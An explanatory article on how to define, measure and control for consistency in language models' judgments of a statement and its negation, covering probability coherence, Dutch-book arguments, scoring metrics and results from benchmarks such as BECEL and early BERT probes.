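# Consistency of language model judgments on a statement and its negation

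## What does it mean for a model to be consistent about a statement and its negation?

A language model is a program that continues text, and modern chatbots are built on such models. A model is consistent about a statement and its negation if it gives opposite answers when asked separately whether each is true. The answers should be opposite because exactly one of the two is true. Researchers use this requirement to test models' answers and to search their internal activity for a signal that separates truths from falsehoods.

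Take "The Danube flows through Vienna" and "The Danube does not flow through Vienna". Put each to a model in a fresh conversation, ask whether it is true, and accept only yes or no. Four outcomes are possible:

| "The Danube flows through Vienna" | "The Danube does not flow through Vienna" | Consistent? | Which answers are correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | both |
| no | yes | yes | neither |
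| yes | yes | no | only the first |
| no | no | no | only the second |

A negation pair is a statement and its negation, put to the same model in separate questions. A model shows negation consistency on the pair when it gives opposite verdicts, as in the top two rows. The bottom two rows show same-side answers, meaning yes to both or no to both. The model in the second row is consistent, but both of its answers about the Danube are wrong.

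### The requirement for verdicts and for probabilities

The requirement for verdicts rests on two principles that go back to Aristotle. The law of non-contradiction allows at most one of a statement and its negation to be true, and the law of excluded middle requires at least one to be true. Together, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006), they imply that exactly one is true. So a model asked whether each is true should answer yes to exactly one of them.

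Often a bare yes or no is too crude, and what one wants from the model is a probability. Write S for the statement and p(S) for the probability that the model gives it. The requirement then becomes

p(S) + p(not S) = 1.

Under the standard axioms of probability, the probabilities of S and not-S must sum to 1. S and not-S cannot both be true, so p(S or not S) = p(S) + p(not S) by the additivity axiom. "S or not S" is always true, so its probability is 1 by the normalisation axiom. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, call this result complementarity. A model's signed deviation from it is p(S) + p(not S) − 1, which is positive when the model leans towards accepting both statements and negative when it leans towards rejecting both.

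The probability form is stricter than the verdict form. Suppose we count a probability above 0.5 as a yes and one below 0.5 as a no. A model that gives 0.9 to S and 0.3 to not-S is then consistent in its verdicts but not in its probabilities, which sum to 1.2. If the two probabilities do sum to one, they cannot both be above 0.5 or both below it, so the verdicts are never both yes or both no.

### The sure-loss argument

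In the early twentieth century, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the classic argument for why the probabilities of S and its negation should sum to 1 and not, say, 1.3. It treats probabilities as prices for bets. Someone who gives S a probability of 0.7 should regard 0.70 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if S is true and nothing otherwise.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes a system that judges one claim twice. It gives a probability of 0.7 when asked whether the claim is supported and 0.6 when asked whether it is unsupported. If a bookmaker sells the system a ticket on each answer at those prices, the system pays 1.30. Each ticket pays 1 if its answer is correct and nothing otherwise. Exactly one answer is correct, so the system gets back 1 and loses 0.30, which is its signed deviation. If the probabilities sum to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.3, the bookmaker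 instead buys both tickets from the system for 0.70 and is certain to receive 1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is called a Dutch book.

According to de Finetti's theorem, which Andrews (2026) sets out in *Revealed Rationality*, a set of probabilities avoids every Dutch book if and only if some single probability measure fits all of them. For an ordinary statement and its negation, taken alone, the axioms therefore require only that the two probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one. Larger sets of related statements must meet further conditions, and probabilities that meet all the conditions are called coherent.

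The argument is weak as a literal warning about losing money. A language model does not usually bet, and a person with incoherent probabilities can decline the tickets or never meet a clever bookmaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also notes the philosopher Alan Hájek's point that the same incoherent prices guarantee a gain if the direction of the bets is reversed. Ramsey and de Finetti saw incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, which seems the better reading. A pair of tickets that is certain to return 1 is worth 1, so a system that values the pair at 1.30 has contradicted itself.

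The contradiction causes practical problems even without a bookmaker. Li and colleagues point to automated pipelines that act on a model's probabilities. If a model assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, a fact-checking pipeline with a threshold of 0.5 passes the claim if its designer asked "is it supported?" and flags the same claim if the designer asked "is it not supported?".

Complementarity requires much less than the full set of probability axioms. The axioms require probability 1 for every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has yet proved, and a standard complaint is that it is hard to call a mathematician irrational for being unsure of one. This complaint has little force against complementarity, because a mathematician who has no idea whether a theorem is true can assign 0.5 to it and 0.5 to its negation, which sum to 1. She only needs to recognise that the second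 sentence denies the first.

### When is one sentence really the negation of another?

That recognition is less trivial than it sounds, for people who write test questions as well as for models. "The soup is hot" and "the soup is cold" are opposites, but neither is the negation of the other, because lukewarm soup makes both false. Logicians call such statements contraries, and reserve contradictories for pairs of which exactly one must be true. Contraries obey the law of non-contradiction but not the law of excluded middle. In the derivation above, the additivity step survives and the normalisation step drops out, so all that remains is

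p(hot) + p(cold) ≤ 1.

When a word in a statement is replaced with its antonym, the original and the new statement can often both be false. Answering no to both is then reasonable, though answering yes to both is still a mistake. A benchmark that builds its "negations" this way will therefore count some good answers as errors. There are exceptions. The probabilities that a whole number is odd and that it is even should sum to one, but that is because every whole number is one or the other, not because the words are opposites.

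English can also make it hard to tell a statement's negation from a stronger, opposite claim. "Unhappy" looks like the negation of "happy", but many people are neither. Even a plain "not" tends to be understood in the stronger sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes how listeners take "I don't think it will rain" as "I think it won't", and "not happy" as "rather unhappy".

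A related problem is scope, meaning how much of the sentence the "not" covers. "All birds do not fly" can mean that no bird flies or that not every bird does. Only the second reading is the negation of "All birds fly". On the first reading, both sentences are false, because sparrows fly and penguins don't, so a model that rejects both is correct. The same problem arises in sentences without "all". People generally hear "Beavers don't eat cheese" as a claim about beavers in general, which makes it a contrary of "Beavers eat cheese". The two can both be false if some beavers eat cheese and others don't.

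The safe way to negate "All birds fly" is "It is not the case that all birds fly", but people seldom use this wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logic puts negation outside the whole sentence, but natural languages almost never do. So a test author has to balance clarity against naturalness. Li and colleagues chose "Is it true that the label is not X?", reasoning that readers can take "Is the label not X?" as a leading question.

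Other statements cause trouble even when the "not" is placed carefully. "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king. Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson held that when a statement's presupposition fails, neither the statement nor its ordinary negation is true or false. On their view, it is unclear what probabilities a model should give the two sentences. Bertrand Russell thought the statement was false and its negation ambiguous. If the negation means that France has a king who is not bald, it is also false, and both probabilities should be 0. If it means that there is no bald king of France, it is true, and the probabilities should be 0 for the statement and 1 for the negation. A model that rejects both sentences may do so because France has no king.

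Vague statements raise a similar problem. Many people will say that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald, and some will say that he is both. Philosophers have built logics for each response, and the normalisation step fails in a logic without excluded middle, just as it did for hot and cold. There is no agreement on how a model should judge borderline cases like this, so the practical course is to leave them out of the test.

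Statements about the future do not belong on this list, because the derivation needs only that the two outcomes are incompatible and that one of them will happen. Aristotle questioned whether "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today, but he accepted that there either will or will not be one. A forecaster can therefore assign probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 without settling Aristotle's question.

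### Where a model's probability comes from

So far p(S) has stood for "the probability that the model gives S", but there is no single such number to look up. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). These are probabilities that certain words come next, and a sentence that is certainly true can still be unlikely to be written.

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, conclude that logical errors over negation are unavoidable for models that distribute a total probability of 1 over all strings of a given length. S and not-S are only two of those strings, so if any other string has a nonzero probability, the probabilities of S and not-S add up to less than 1. Their proof covers the probabilities of the two sentences as strings. It doesn't cover probabilities worked out from the model's replies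 to questions about each sentence, which are what nearly every test uses.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes three ways to measure a model's confidence in a statement.

The first-token readout uses the probabilities a model assigns to the first token of its reply to a yes-or-no question. Suppose "yes" has 0.56, "no" has 0.24, and other words share the remaining 0.20. Researchers usually discard the remainder and rescale, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. Rescaling makes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to one question sum to one, but it does not guarantee complementarity, which compares the probability of "yes" to one question with the probability of "yes" to a different question. Keeling and Street object that some of the discarded words, such as "probably" or "unsure", are also answers, and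 that there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably".

A second method is to have the model write the number out. Freedman and Toni asked for a confidence between 0% and 100% and averaged five replies. For two models, they also read the probabilities of the number tokens. In their example, the model gave "95" a probability of 0.803 and "90" a probability of 0.179, and the weighted average over the five most likely numbers was 94. Written numbers tend to be coarse. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 960 written probabilities took only eight distinct values.

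Finally, one can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If 70 out of 100 replies are "yes", the readout is 0.70. The count depends on the temperature T, a setting the user chooses that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens. The model computes a score x for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(x/T).

Temperature can greatly change the probabilities for a negation pair. Suppose that at T = 1 a model says yes to S with probability 0.7 and to not-S with probability 0.6, and otherwise says no. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which raises the probabilities to about 0.84 and 0.69. As T approaches zero, both go to 1, so their sum rises from 1.3 to 2 even though the model hasn't changed. A pair at 0.9 and 0.3 goes to 1 and 0 instead, so its sum falls from 1.2 to 1 and the inconsistency no longer shows. Only a pair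 that sums to 1 at T = 1 does so at every temperature. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at T = 1 with no tokens excluded, since this matches the distribution the model learned in training. For one-word replies, the proportion of yes answers then converges on the first-token probability of yes, before any rescaling.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes the probability of a single next token, the probability of a complete phrase, and a number that the model writes. The choice of measure can change the result. Li and colleagues compared two measures using the same 480 negation pairs and the same open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B. The average signed deviation was −0.264 with the first-token readout, a strong lean towards rejecting both statements, and +0.054 with written numbers, a slight lean towards accepting both.

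Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of belief but find the evidence inconclusive, and they doubt that any of the three methods tracks such beliefs reliably. One reason is that the output probabilities can differ between "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", which mean the same thing. A test of negation consistency doesn't require knowing which readout shows what the model believes, because it applies to whatever number a user would act on. But its result depends on the readout and the wording as well as the model, so a score reported for the model alone is incomplete.

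### Why test for it

Consistency is easy to confuse with accuracy and calibration. A model is accurate when its answers match the facts. The model in the second row of the Danube table got every answer wrong, so it had no accuracy at all. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the statements are true, so about 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely turn out true.

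Measuring either of those requires knowing the right answers. A negation pair needs no answer key, because if a model says yes to both statements, at least one reply is wrong, even if we don't know which. The test therefore works where answers are missing or slow to arrive, as with forecasts, disputed history or questions too hard for the graders. Freedman and Toni built their dataset from 517 claims whose truth is unsettled, which would be useless for an ordinary quiz. Andrews adds that test questions of this kind are easy to generate in bulk, because the way they are constructed determines how they are logically related. We learn much less from a pass than from a failure, since a model's probabilities can be coherent but very inaccurate.

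## How is negation consistency measured?

The simplest way to score a model on a set of negation pairs is to count the pairs on which it gives the same verdict twice. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, a benchmark for several kinds of consistency, define this share as

τ = 1 − (1/n) Σ 1[M(S) ≠ M(not S)].

Here n is the number of pairs, M(S) is the model's verdict on S, and 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A model that gives opposite verdicts on every pair has a τ of 0. A model that answers yes to everything has a τ of 1, and one that flips a coin for each answer averages 0.5.

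The formula counts a pair as consistent whenever the model's two verdicts differ. In a yes-or-no test, two different verdicts are always opposites. But some tasks in the benchmark have three possible verdicts, such as whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If the model switches from "entails" to "neither" when the second sentence is negated, the pair counts as consistent, even though the right answer was "contradicts".

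High accuracy does not guarantee a low τ. Jang and colleagues illustrate this with ten pairs and a model that gets 80% of the statements and 80% of the negations right, so it makes two errors on each side. If the four errors fall in four different pairs, each of those pairs has one right and one wrong answer, which means the model gave the same answer to both sentences, and τ is 40%. If the errors fall in the same two pairs, both answers in each of those pairs are wrong but opposite, and τ is 0.

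For a model that gives probabilities, the equivalent count needs a threshold. Li and colleagues count a pair as same-side when

(p(S) − 0.5)(p(not S) − 0.5) > 0,

which is true if both probabilities are above 0.5 or both are below it. The same-side rate is the share of such pairs. It is worth splitting the rate into double acceptances and double rejections, since they are opposite faults.

The threshold has to be 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, a perfectly consistent model that gives 0.7 and 0.3 would correctly reject both statements. Even at 0.5, the measure misses some inconsistent pairs in which one probability is exactly 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 sum to 1.4, but the pair isn't counted as inconsistent because the product is zero. This matters for written probabilities, which tend to be round numbers.

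### Measuring the size of the deviation

The same-side rate ignores how large an inconsistency is. A pair at 0.51 and 0.51 fails, while a pair at 0.99 and 0.49 passes. The usual remedy is the mean absolute deviation, which is the average over all pairs of

|p(S) + p(not S) − 1|.

Pairs from the same test item are not independent. Li and colleagues used items with three possible labels, so each item produced three pairs. They averaged within each item before averaging across items, and they kept each item's pairs together when computing the margin of error.

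Averaging the signed deviation instead shows which way a model leans, but *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) warns that opposing errors can cancel out. For example, a model that gives 0.8 and 0.5 to one pair and 0.4 and 0.3 to another has signed deviations of +0.3 and −0.3. These average to zero, although the mean absolute deviation is 0.3. When the two averages are equal in size, all the deviations are in the same direction. Reporting both averages shows how much of the inconsistency is in one direction and how much cancels out.

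Sometimes we can also tell whether the lean comes from the statements or from their negations. Suppose exactly one of three labels applies to each item and we ask about all three. The probabilities of "the label is X" should then average 1/3, and those of "the label is not X" should average 2/3, whichever labels are correct. A model that averages 0.40 and 0.70 is too high by about 0.07 on the statements and 0.03 on the negations, which add up to its mean signed deviation of 0.10. Li and colleagues used this decomposition to compare systems with similar overall leans.

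A further option is to measure the deviation on the log-odds scale. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability x is log(x / (1 − x)), where log is the natural logarithm. The logit of 1 − x is minus the logit of x, so the logits of a consistent pair sum to zero. The deviation is

|logit p(S) + logit p(not S)|.

On this scale, a change in probability near 0 or 1 counts for much more than an equal change near 0.5. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 hardly affects the odds, but going from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles them, from 49:1 to 99:1.

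The logits of 0 and 1 are infinite, so researchers have to clip probabilities before computing the log-odds deviation, and the result depends on where they clip. If a model assigns a probability of 1.00 to a statement and 0.02 to its negation, the deviation is 0.70 when probabilities are capped at 0.99, but 3.0 when they are capped at 0.999. Li and colleagues clip at 0.01 and 0.99 and treat the log-odds deviation as a secondary check.

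### Scoring a group of questions together

The measures so far compare a model's answers only with each other. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, a reading-comprehension benchmark, also compare them with the correct answers. They put the same question to a model about four versions of a passage. The original contains a negated statement, and the others paraphrase the statement, change what the negation covers, or remove the negation. The model passes the group only if it gets all four answers right:

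group consistency = (1/G) Σ_g Π_{i in g} 1[M(xᵢ) = yᵢ].

G is the number of groups, xᵢ is a question with one version of its passage, and yᵢ is the correct answer. The product is 1 if every answer in the group is right, and 0 otherwise. Ravichander and colleagues also score smaller groups that pair the original passage with one edited version.

An answer key is necessary here because removing a negation from a passage changed the correct answer for only about 78% of the questions, so a model that gives the same answer twice may be right both times. But using an answer key means the score mixes consistency with accuracy. For example, the model from the Danube table that was wrong about both sentences would have a perfect τ of 0 but a group consistency of 0, the lowest possible score.

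Group scores also fall quickly as groups get larger. If a model gets 80% of questions right and its errors are independent, it will get every question right in 64% of groups of two and 41% of groups of four. So a group score of 41% doesn't by itself show that the model has particular trouble with negation, and scores for groups of different sizes are not comparable.

### The arbitrage metric

Another measure, based on the sure-loss argument, is the profit that a trader can guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. But if the prices stay fixed, the trader can repeat the same winning bet forever, so every inconsistent pair yields unlimited profit, however small the inconsistency.

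One solution, used in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), is to let the trader bet at most 1 unit in total. With prices of 0.70 and 0.60, the trader sells half a ticket on each statement, collects 0.65, pays out 0.50 whichever statement is true, and keeps 0.15. For a negation pair, the guaranteed profit is always half the absolute deviation, so it provides no additional information.

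The profit measure is more useful for larger sets of related questions. For these sets, the profit equals the smallest number c such that changing each probability by at most c can make the whole set coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) traces this equivalence to earlier work on measuring incoherence. Adding questions to a set can raise the profit but never lower it, so models need to be compared on the same questions.

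Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead let the prices move as the trader bets. They treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated bookmaker that changes its price in response to each trade. A trader who moves the price of a statement from q to r gains

- log r − log q if the statement turns out true, and
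- log(1 − r) − log(1 − q) if it turns out false.

Write a for p(S) and b for p(not S). The trader moves the price of S from a to some value p, and the price of not-S from b to 1 − p, so that the new prices are consistent. If S is true, not-S is false, and the trader's total gain is

(log p − log a) + (log p − log(1 − b)) = 2 log p − log[a(1 − b)].

If S is false, the total gain is

(log(1 − p) − log(1 − a)) + (log(1 − p) − log b) = 2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)b].

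Raising p increases the gain in the first case and reduces it in the second. The trader wants the smaller of the two gains to be as large as possible, and this happens where they are equal. Setting them equal gives

p / (1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b),

and therefore

p = √(a(1 − b)) / [√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

When we substitute this p into either gain, everything cancels except the denominator, and the guaranteed profit is

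V = −2 log(√(p(S)(1 − p(not S))) + √((1 − p(S))p(not S))).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to S and 0.60 to its negation, the trader moves the prices to 0.555 and 0.445 and earns a profit of 0.095 whether S is true or false. If the two probabilities are consistent, the two square roots sum to 1 and V is 0.

Paleka and colleagues fail a pair when V is 0.01 or more, which is about its value when a model gives a statement and its negation probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60. They allow some slack because a reasonable forecaster might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They derive scores in the same way for other checks, such as whether a model gives equal probabilities to two wordings of one question, and because all the scores are in units of profit, one can add them up. V also handles a single extreme probability better than the log-odds deviation does. For probabilities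 of 1.00 and 0.02, V is 0.020 without clipping. But V is infinite if a model gives both statements 1 or both 0, so an average still needs a limit on extreme probabilities.

Paleka and colleagues have a second measure, based on statistical noise. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the world n times and reports how often S occurs, then runs a fresh set of simulations for not-S. Chance alone would keep the two probabilities from summing to exactly 1, and would move the sum most when they are near 0.5. The measure divides the deviation by a term that reflects this:

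v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. A pair fails if v is above 0.129, which is 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster that runs 400 simulations. Paleka and colleagues chose 400 so that the cutoff would roughly match a V of 0.01, not as an estimate of how noisy any real model is.

### Three pairs compared

The table applies these measures to three pairs of probabilities. In each column heading, p(S) comes first and p(not S) second.

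| Measure | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.97, 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-side at 0.5? | yes | yes | no |
| Signed deviation | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Absolute deviation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Profit with capped stakes | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Log-odds deviation | 1.25 | 0.40 | 1.58 |
| Arbitrage metric V | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Noise-based measure v | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

All three pairs fail both of Paleka and colleagues' cutoffs, though 0.55 and 0.55 fails only narrowly. That pair has the same absolute deviation as 0.97 and 0.13. Of the two, only 0.55 and 0.55 is same-side, but V is almost four times as large for 0.97 and 0.13.

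The log-odds deviation compares the probability a model gives S with 1 minus the probability it gives the negation. It is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds for these two values differ. A model that gives 0.55 to both statements has given S both 0.55 and 0.45. Those are odds of about 1.2 to 1 and 0.8 to 1, which differ by a factor of 1.5. For a model that gives 0.70 to S and 0.60 to the negation, the factor is 3.5. A model that gives 0.97 and 0.13 has given S both 0.97 and 0.87. Those odds are about 32 to 1 and 6.7 to 1, which differ by a factor of almost 5, so this pair is the worst of the three on the log-odds scale.

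V is a compromise between the two scales. For small deviations it is roughly

V ≈ d² / (4m(1 − m)),

where d is the deviation and m is the midpoint of the two probabilities for S. The term m(1 − m) is largest at 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1, so a deviation of 0.10 costs more at a midpoint of 0.92 than at 0.50. Because the formula squares the deviation, 0.70 and 0.60 still has the highest V. The cutoff behaves accordingly. Around 0.5 a pair can deviate by almost 0.10 before it fails, but around 0.95 it can deviate by only about 0.04.

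Paleka and colleagues consider it counterintuitive to score 0.50 and 0.60 the same as 0.89 and 0.01, as the absolute deviation does. Their objection seems right for only some uses. If S is "the bridge will survive the storm", a model that gives S 0.97 and its negation 0.13 has put the risk of collapse at 3% in one answer and 13% in the other, and an insurer's premium would more than quadruple if it used the second answer instead of the first. But if the only decision is whether S is more likely than not, 0.97 and 0.13 lead to the same decision, while 0.55 and 0.55 lead to opposite decisions depending on how someone phrases the question. No single measure serves both purposes, so a study should report at least the same-side rate and one measure of the size of the inconsistency.

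### Controls

A deviation from one can have causes that have little to do with negation. Four controls help to rule them out.

Many models give slightly different answers each time they are asked the same question. These random errors cancel in the mean signed deviation but not in the mean absolute deviation. If a model is perfectly coherent on average but each answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.03, its mean absolute deviation would still be about 0.034.

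To estimate this noise floor, Li and colleagues ask every question twice. Write s and n for the first answers to S and not-S, and s′ and n′ for the second. The noise floor is the average over all pairs of

|(s − s′) + (n − n′)| / √2.

Subtracting the second answers from the first removes any stable inconsistency and leaves only the noise from both rounds. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this noise is √2 times as large as the noise from one round, so the difference is divided by √2. Suppose a model first gives 0.70 and 0.60, then 0.66 and 0.61. The sums are 1.30 and 1.27, so the pair contributes 0.03 / √2, or about 0.02, to the floor. The first sum's deviation of 0.30 from 1 is far too large to be noise.

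One can also average the repeated answers before computing the deviation. Andrews and Sarkar point out that averaging can never make their measure worse but helps little if the answers hardly vary. In their main test, 95% of answers were identical across all five repeats. They also calculate that rounding to four decimal places can account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

**Matching on confidence.** A model that answers near 0 or 1 has little room to deviate as long as its two answers are on opposite sides. If it always gives 0.95 to one statement in a pair and 0.05 to the other, its deviation is zero. A more cautious model that gives 0.60 and 0.45 deviates by 0.05, so a comparison of mean deviations would favour the more confident model, even though the cautious one may have a better sense of its own uncertainty. When Dragonevskiy trained models for coherence, a model with 7 billion parameters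 had near-zero incoherence but also near-maximal confidence on most items.

To control for confidence in S, Li and colleagues compare two systems only on pairs where their probabilities for S differ by at most 0.10. If one system is still more consistent on those pairs, its confidence in S cannot explain the difference. Matching reduced their sample from 480 pairs to 253. It also doesn't detect a model that gives 0.5 to everything. Such a model has a deviation of zero on every pair but gives the user no information, so a consistency score needs some check that the answers are informative.

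**A paraphrase control.** Adding "not" changes the wording of a question as well as its meaning, and a change of wording alone can shift a model's answer. A fair test therefore also asks about a paraphrase of S, here called S*, and compares

|p(S) − p(S*)| with |p(S) + p(not S) − 1|.

A model's inconsistency rate on statements and their negations is evidence of a problem with negation in particular only to the extent that it exceeds the model's inconsistency rate on paraphrases. Repeated questions can't replace the paraphrases, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same words will show no inconsistency when a question is repeated but may still be sensitive to rewording.

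The arbitrage metric makes it easy to compare negations with paraphrases, since V for a paraphrase uses the same formula with p(S*) in place of 1 − p(not S). A model that gives two wordings 0.70 and 0.40 scores 0.095, the same as one that gives 0.70 to a statement and 0.60 to its negation. Paleka and colleagues ran both checks on o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, and the average V on questions from forecasting websites was 0.07 for each. Without the paraphrase check, one might have blamed negation for what could be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues had no paraphrase check and acknowledge that wording may explain part of their result. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* includes paraphrases matched to the statements as a control.

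Li and colleagues repeat their comparison without the labels "contradiction" and "negative", because negating these labels creates a double negative in meaning, even with only one "not". For example, if the possible labels for a pair of sentences are "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", a model might misread "the label is not contradiction" as "the label is entailment". That mistake would come from misunderstanding an awkward sentence rather than from failing to relate a plain statement to its negation.

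Removing these sentences made the first-token readout look less consistent in their test, because it had been most consistent on those labels. They also ask about the same event without using "not", for example "Is it true that the label is either entailment or neutral?". If the probability for this question and the probability of "contradiction" also fail to sum to one, the word "not" cannot fully explain the inconsistency.

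## What have tests with yes-or-no answers found?

The first researchers to test language models on negation could not easily use yes-or-no questions, because the leading models of 2019 weren't built to answer questions. Google trained BERT, the best known of them, to guess missing words in ordinary text. So they gave BERT sentences with a gap at the end and compared the words it filled in when the sentence contained "not" and when it didn't.

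In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) negated 42,867 sentences from an existing test of factual knowledge. BERT-large, the bigger of two versions of BERT, completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave the word a higher probability after "cannot". It also completed "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". On the largest group, about 20,000 facts from the database Wikidata, BERT-large's top word was the same with and without the negation 45% of the time. One version of ELMo, an older model, had the same top word 89% of the time.

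The models did respond to other added words, even irrelevant ones. BERT-large, which changed its answers too little when "not" was added, switched from "fly" to "talk" when Kassner and Schütze put the word "Talk?" in front of "Birds can". On 146 commonsense items that it had completed correctly, a misleading word of this kind made it fail 83% of the time.

Fill-in-the-blank prompts are a poor test of negated sentences, though, because "Birds cannot" has thousands of true completions and the model must produce a word even when it has no useful answer. Some of BERT's answers were also sensible, such as "Ferrari" for "Lexus is not owned by".

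Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, fixed two candidate words in advance. After "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", she compared the probability of "bird" with that of "tree". Across 72 simple sentences like these, both sizes of BERT gave the word that made the sentence true the higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negative ones.

Her sentences came from a 1983 experiment that measured people's electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word appeared. That response showed the same pattern, with "bird" as the more expected word even after "A robin is not a". So the BERT predictions behind the 0% resembled a fast human reaction rather than a considered judgment.

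Ettinger also tried 16 items from a later study of people, some of which used "not" more naturally, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very" followed by "easy" or "difficult". BERT-large gave the true word the higher probability in all the natural negative sentences, but in none of the less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad". Sixteen items are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large enough to suggest that odd-sounding test sentences can make a model look worse at negation than it is in everyday use.

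Filling a gap is also a different task from judging whether a sentence is true. Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT model on an artificial world of 200 subjects and 20 adjectives, with sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad". For 30% of the subjects, they left out either all the positive sentences or all the negative ones. The model filled the gap correctly in about 90% of the sentences it had trained on and 20% of those left out. After further training in labelling sentences as true or false, it labelled every test sentence correctly. In this artificial world, where the facts were very regular, the model learned to judge negated sentences that it usually could not complete.

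### BECEL's negation pairs

BECEL, the benchmark by Jang and colleagues, tested whether models could do this with ordinary English. They trained 14 models further on standard language tasks, then compared each model's verdicts on the original test items with its verdicts on edited ones. The benchmark covers four kinds of logical consistency:

- Negational consistency requires a different verdict when the meaning of a sentence is reversed.
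- Symmetric consistency requires the same verdict when two sentences swap places, for example when the question is whether they mean the same thing.
- Transitive consistency requires that if A implies B and B implies C, the model also accepts that A implies C.
- Additive consistency requires that if a model calls each of two film reviews negative, it also calls the two reviews joined together negative.

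Four of the tasks have negated items. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. In MRPC, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. In RTE and SNLI, it decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis.

Jang and colleagues made the negated items in two ways. If a sentence had a single verb, they inserted "not" or a similar expression. Otherwise they could replace one adjective or adverb with an antonym from a database of word relations. Three crowdworkers then rated how similar each new sentence was to the original on a scale from 1 to 5, and Jang and colleagues kept only those with an average of 2 or less. Finally, they removed ambiguous and ungrammatical items by hand.

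They negated only items whose original answer was positive, meaning "true", "equivalent" or "entailment". If a premise entails that a man is wearing a blue shirt, it contradicts the claim that he is not. But if the premise doesn't mention his clothes, a model should answer "neutral" both before and after the negation.

The table gives τ, the percentage of pairs in which a model gave the statement and its negation the same verdict, for five of the 14 models. Lower is better, and the number of pairs is in brackets.

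| Model | BoolQ (401) | MRPC (290) | RTE (153) | SNLI (2,204) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.2 | 90.3 | 76.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 75.3 | 89.5 | 52.3 | 13.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 40.8 | 84.2 | 24.6 | 5.9 |
| Electra-large | 42.3 | 77.0 | 17.3 | 5.4 |
| T5-large | 19.7 | 25.2 | 15.9 | 5.8 |

BERT-base usually gave a negated BoolQ question the same answer as the original, so it scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing on the negated questions.

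BECEL also includes paraphrases, which allow a rough version of the paraphrase control, though they don't come from the same items as the negations. BERT-base wrongly changed its verdict on 20.5% of paraphrased BoolQ questions and wrongly kept it on 87.2% of negated ones. For T5-large, the figures were 10.9% and 19.7%. Ordinary sensitivity to wording can't easily explain a gap as wide as BERT-base's. If anything, BERT-base was not sensitive enough, since a model that ignored every small edit would be consistent on every paraphrase and inconsistent on every negation.

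Negation was also much harder than symmetry. On MRPC, BERT-base changed its answer in 7.6% of cases when the order of the two sentences was reversed. Five people who answered 30 questions each changed theirs in 0.7% of cases. Jang and colleagues do not give a human figure for negation.

BERT-base did badly on BoolQ partly because it had barely learned the task. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, was 66.6 on ordinary BoolQ questions, while T5-large scored 83.8. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the inconsistency. Electra-large scored 87.1, higher than T5-large, yet it gave the same verdict on both halves of a pair more than twice as often. Size didn't reliably predict consistency either. The large version of ERNIE 2.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, had a τ of 66.8% on BoolQ, against 62.4% for the base version.

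Jang and colleagues found that on most tasks the models were at least as confident in their contradictory verdicts as in their consistent ones, so a user could not have caught the contradictions by discarding low-confidence answers.

### Why SNLI looked easy

Every model in the table did far better on SNLI than on BoolQ or MRPC. Jang and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation. Almost 68% of the SNLI training examples with a negation in the hypothesis had that label. A model that used this shortcut would get every negated SNLI item right without reading the premise, because all of those items come from entailments.

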